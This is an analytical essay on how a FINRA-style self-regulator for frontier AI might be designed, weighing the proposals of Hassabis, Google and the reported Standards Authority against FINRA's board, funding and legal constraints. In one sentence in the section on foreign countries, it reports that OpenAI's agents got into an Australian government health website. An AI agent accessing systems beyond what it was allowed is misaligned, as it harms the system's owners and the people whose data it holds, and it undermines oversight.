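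Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA, and its brokers must register and pass exams. FINRA can fine or expel a firm and ban an individual from the business for life. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. Robinhood, a share-trading app, had given customers misleading information and suffered serious outages.

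FINRA's staff draft new rules, often publish them for comment, and send them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The SEC usually takes comments from anyone before it approves or rejects a rule. Investors who think FINRA has ignored them can therefore raise the same objection with the SEC, which can reject the rule. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

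FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. FINRA reserves three of the industry seats for small firms, which elect their own governors. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a firm in the industry.

### FINRA's record and its critics

The public majority followed a scandal at the NASD. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, the exchange that the NASD ran. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was therefore at least a quarter of a dollar, and investors paid it each time they bought and then sold a share. Dealers began quoting odd eighths in several of the biggest shares as soon as newspapers reported the finding.

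The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry, make its regulatory arm more independent and spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. The NASD had protected its members at the public's expense while the SEC was supervising it, and two academics using public data were the first to discover this.

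Adding outsiders to the board did not prevent later failures. Allen Stanford ran a fraud of about $7 billion, selling certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua through a brokerage firm in Texas. FINRA's own review found in 2009 that its staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The staff did not pursue these warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within their authority. An AI standards body whose rules covered only released models could likewise fail to pursue a warning about a model that a company used internally.

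FINRA can also be slow to remove people who break the rules. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry again within a year. The economists could measure this because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, something most self-regulators don't do.

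Other critics think FINRA has too much power. Hester Peirce, a lawyer who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA was no longer really self-regulatory because outsiders held most of its board seats, yet it was not subject to many of the rules that make government agencies accountable. Her criticism is hard to reconcile with the complaint that FINRA is too close to the industry, but each could be right about different decisions.

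FINRA membership is compulsory, so there are no comparable firms outside it to show how much misconduct it prevents. The case for FINRA rests mainly on its powers, which are much stronger than a trade association's. A self-regulator for AI that copied FINRA's board but not its compulsory membership or SEC oversight would lose most of those powers.

### The proposal from Demis Hassabis

In June 2026 Google proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO, which industry would fund and the government would supervise. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers would certify their own compliance before releasing a significantly more capable model. Audit firms would review each company once a year, at first mainly to check whether it had followed its own stated process.

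Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published his own proposal on July 14. He wanted the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

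Industry would pay for the standards body, and participation would later become compulsory. Non-frontier models from startups and academic researchers would be exempt. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes this exemption as a way to avoid the accusation that large companies wanted to hold back small ones.

Hassabis's version is stronger than Google's in one important way, because an outside body would run the tests, whereas under FARO the developer would still decide whether its model was ready and auditors would come in later. But a 30-day review is short if the tests find something unexpected, and until participation became compulsory, a company that expected a bad result could keep its model out.

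Amodei of Anthropic wanted a government agency instead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his idea to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and said the agency could block model releases from its first day. Both men would apply the rules only to the most powerful models, so they disagreed mainly about who should make the final decision.

The Trump administration seemed interested for a while. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC.

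### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost everything else known about the plan comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the original report of September 24, said the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

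*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told them to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved. The body would therefore have to start without the supervision that makes FINRA's rules binding, and might get it only if its critics in the industry dropped their opposition.

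The Authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also decide what qualifications auditors need and what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The Authority's organisers were still debating whether it should test models itself. Some thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had too few resources to do the testing alone.

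These powers would fill gaps in the White House accord and in the companies' vague promises. But Stan reported that nobody had explained how the Authority would enforce its standards.

The reports named possible leaders but did not describe how the board would divide its seats. The organisers had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for chief executive. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a list for chair. Choosing people from both parties might help the Authority survive a change of government. The organisers had not yet contacted some of the people on the lists, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

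The possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI. As an adviser to the Authority, she could help set the qualifications for organisations like her own. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know far more about testing AI models than most candidates would, so excluding them might do more harm than good. They could instead step aside from decisions that affect their own organisations.

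Meta opposes the idea. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised Trump against an industry standards body. Gold's sources are anonymous, but Zuckerberg's published views fit the report. Pielemeier and colleagues cite an essay in which he rejected review before release and warned that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. He proposed instead that companies share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training. This could reveal some dangers earlier than a test just before release, but the government would need its own people and standards to benefit from the arrangement.

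The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The table compares the proposals for it with FINRA and with Hassabis's plan.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, from unnamed sources, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Would include eminent scientists | Possible chairs named, seats not described |
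| Funding | Member firms | Industry | No details reported |
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Undecided |
| Powers | Writes rules, inspects, fines, expels and bans | Tests models, could coordinate a slowdown | Sets standards for tests, incident reports and auditors; enforcement undefined |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |

### Money and seats

Relying on industry money is riskier for a standards body with few members. Suppose the body employs 200 specialists at $1 million each, the pay that Thomas thinks good AI engineers require. If three companies share the $200 million cost equally and one leaves in protest at a ruling, the body loses a third of its budget. FINRA, by contrast, can anger most of its 3,000 firms one at a time without risking its finances.

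Thomas's remedy is a charge on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. The law would set upper and lower limits to keep the body from being underfunded or growing without control. This would be much better than contributions from the developers the body inspects, but there would still be some overlap, since Google both develops AI and sells computing power. More importantly, no company could stop paying after a decision it disliked.

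Thomas would also give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry governors. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so no firm would have a seat of its own. A new independent governor would need approval from most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independents. On a board like FINRA's, with 10 industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five could block her. Thomas wants this double approval so that companies respect the governors. But severe critics of the industry would rarely be approved, and after several rounds of replacements the independents could come to resemble one another while still outnumbering the industry governors.

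Thomas suggests that the law either name the first board's independent governors or set up a committee to select them, with members from industry, the supervising agency, politics and civil society. Using such a committee to fill a few of the later vacancies too would make this drift less likely. He also recommends long, staggered terms, which would help because no company or president could replace the whole board at once.

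A governor who is independent of the companies also doesn't necessarily represent the public. FINRA's definition of a public governor could admit a retired executive who has cut her business ties, and investors do not elect these governors. If an AI body decides how much risk people must accept, it should probably have some governors whose job is to represent those people, alongside specialists who can judge the tests.

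### Legal limits on a private regulator

Rival companies can break competition law by agreeing to hold back products. If three AI developers agreed to delay their new models, a court might have to decide whether they were protecting the public or restricting competition. The slowdown that Hassabis wants his standards body to coordinate would be particularly exposed to this legal risk. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt cooperation on safety from competition law. Until then, he says, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects participants from competition lawsuits.

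The Constitution also limits how much power the government can give a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private group's rules are legally binding only if a government agency approves them. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily prevented FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to rewrite a private body's rules. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission that power over the horse racing regulator's rules in 2022, after an appeals court found the original law unconstitutional.

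A purely voluntary Authority would mostly avoid this problem because its standards would not have the force of law. The problem would arise if Congress later made membership compulsory. A supervising agency would therefore be needed for legal reasons as well as to make the rules credible.

The agency could also make the body work faster. Thomas notes that a self-regulator under no pressure would do best to write one set of rules that met its legal duties and then stop. He would let the agency request a rule by a set date and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. The nuclear operators' institute benefited from a similar threat because it was backed by a regulator that could close plants.

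But a supervisor that can rewrite rules can also abuse that power. Thomas argues that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor would be under political control. He would limit the subjects it could address, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts review its decisions. He also relies on the private board for independence, because the president could not remove its members. That independence would be limited, though, because the supervisor in his design would approve the budget and could veto new governors.

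Congress could avoid some of these difficulties by creating an ordinary agency with high salaries, industry funding and quick procedures. Thomas accepts that this could work in theory but says Congress has never given an agency all of those features, whereas it has repeatedly given them to self-regulators. This is a practical argument for the FINRA model, and it would be much weaker if Congress were willing to create such an agency for AI.

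### Smaller developers and business users

Whoever decides which companies count as frontier developers also decides who pays for compliance and who votes. Li reported that the Authority itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people feared these developers would face an entry barrier they had not helped design.

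Thomas would let the supervising agency set the threshold because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. He would start with developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and switch to a capability test once researchers have a reliable one. Startups above the threshold would be voting members. Companies that offer open-weight models to others would have to follow the agency's rules without belonging to the body, which addresses the safety concern but leaves them without a vote.

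Another remedy is to reserve seats for small firms, as FINRA does. An AI body could keep a seat or two for its smallest members and let only those members elect the representatives. It could also charge them less and publish its tests early enough for them to prepare. A startup's representative would then have a chance to object to a rule that favours large companies before the vote, though the rule might still pass.

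Some very large companies have also complained of being left out. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines say companies like theirs have "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy. On November 19, they launched America's AI Deployer Council, a group for businesses that use AI in their work.

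The council raised two problems. First, AI developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using the affected models, so those businesses may be managing the risk without knowing about it. Second, if someone abruptly shuts down a model for safety reasons, companies that have built it into critical systems could face new dangers. A hospital or an airline would know much more than an AI developer about what happens in the hours after such a shutdown.

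If JPMorgan and Pfizer feel ignored, smaller businesses and ordinary people probably have even less say. But giving the council a seat would add another business interest, one that also wants to promote AI's benefits to a sceptical public. This could improve the rules on incidents and shutdowns without giving people outside business any more influence.

### Countries without a vote

An American body would write rules for models that people use worldwide. Thomas would require foreign companies to follow its rules to sell in the United States, but would not let them vote. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write, and that testing for cyber and biological threats requires security clearances that foreigners cannot get. Those are good reasons to keep foreign companies off the board, but they don't address the concerns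 of foreign governments, whose citizens may suffer if the American tests are too lenient.

OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, and the government considered the way it learned of the incident inadequate. On November 10, 2026, it announced plans for its own AI law and regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. The government has not yet set the thresholds and penalties, and says it will consult on the details.

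Other countries have tried to win influence through joint statements. In November, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined ten AI companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which the companies promised to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the agreement.

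King Charles launched a set of principles with AI companies on December 4. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the drafters did not intend them to shape future regulation. Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, backed the principles and said such questions "cannot be left to technologists alone". That view is slightly at odds with his own proposal, in which technologists' companies would fund the body and prominent scientists would help run it, though federal supervision would give elected politicians some control.

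In the long term, Google proposes reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. This would suit the United States and China, if they trusted each other's tests. It would do little for Australia or Kenya, which have no frontier developers to test and would only be accepting other countries' judgements. A better arrangement for them would include access to the test results, the right to refuse a model, and perhaps a few seats on the committee that designs the tests.

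### The slower, more open route through INCITS

American industry also has an established way of writing standards with its critics present. In June 2026, a consensus process for AI standards opened through INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits INCITS and requires it to follow rules on who may take part.

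Under ANSI's rules, anyone directly and materially affected by a standard may participate, though INCITS charges its members fees. The committee must put the draft out for public comment, consider written objections, and tell each objector the outcome. People who think it broke the rules can appeal. Consensus means substantial agreement, so a single company cannot block a standard the way it can block a joint pledge by refusing to sign.

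ANSI also requires balance. The committee sorts its members into interest groups, such as producers and users, and for safety standards no group should normally hold more than a third of the seats. On a board of 22, that would limit industry to seven seats, compared with the ten it has at FINRA. But if AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies count as three separate groups, together they could fill the whole committee.

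A standards body that is open to everyone also needs a rule to balance the interests of its voters, as a dispute over electrical wiring shows. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, considered allowing plastic pipes for wires in more buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under competition law, although the association had found that they broke none of its rules. A wealthy AI company could do the same in any process that let anyone join and vote regardless of employer.

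An open process can also have legal advantages. Federal policy directs agencies to use standards from balanced, open bodies where practical, so an INCITS standard would be easier to include in government contracts than one that three companies wrote for themselves. American law also limits the damages that such a body may have to pay in an antitrust lawsuit, but this limit does not cover the companies that take part.

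INCITS also organises American participation in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. Each participating country has one vote, which gives a country without a frontier developer more influence than it would have over the Authority. Such a country still needs experts who can attend years of technical meetings, and rich countries and companies can provide them much more easily.

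The main objection to consensus standards is that they take too long, often two or three years. A test for dangerous capabilities could be out of date before the committee agreed on it. INCITS also has no inspectors and cannot punish a company that ignores a standard. It is better suited to rules that change slowly, such as what an incident report must contain or when an auditor counts as independent, than to tests for the next model.

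A supervised body could write the urgent tests itself, give them an expiry date, and use INCITS standards for less urgent questions. The companies could start part of this without waiting for Congress, for example by asking INCITS to define "independent auditor" and promising in their contracts to hire only auditors who meet the definition. The first audits under the White House accord will come too soon to use that definition.
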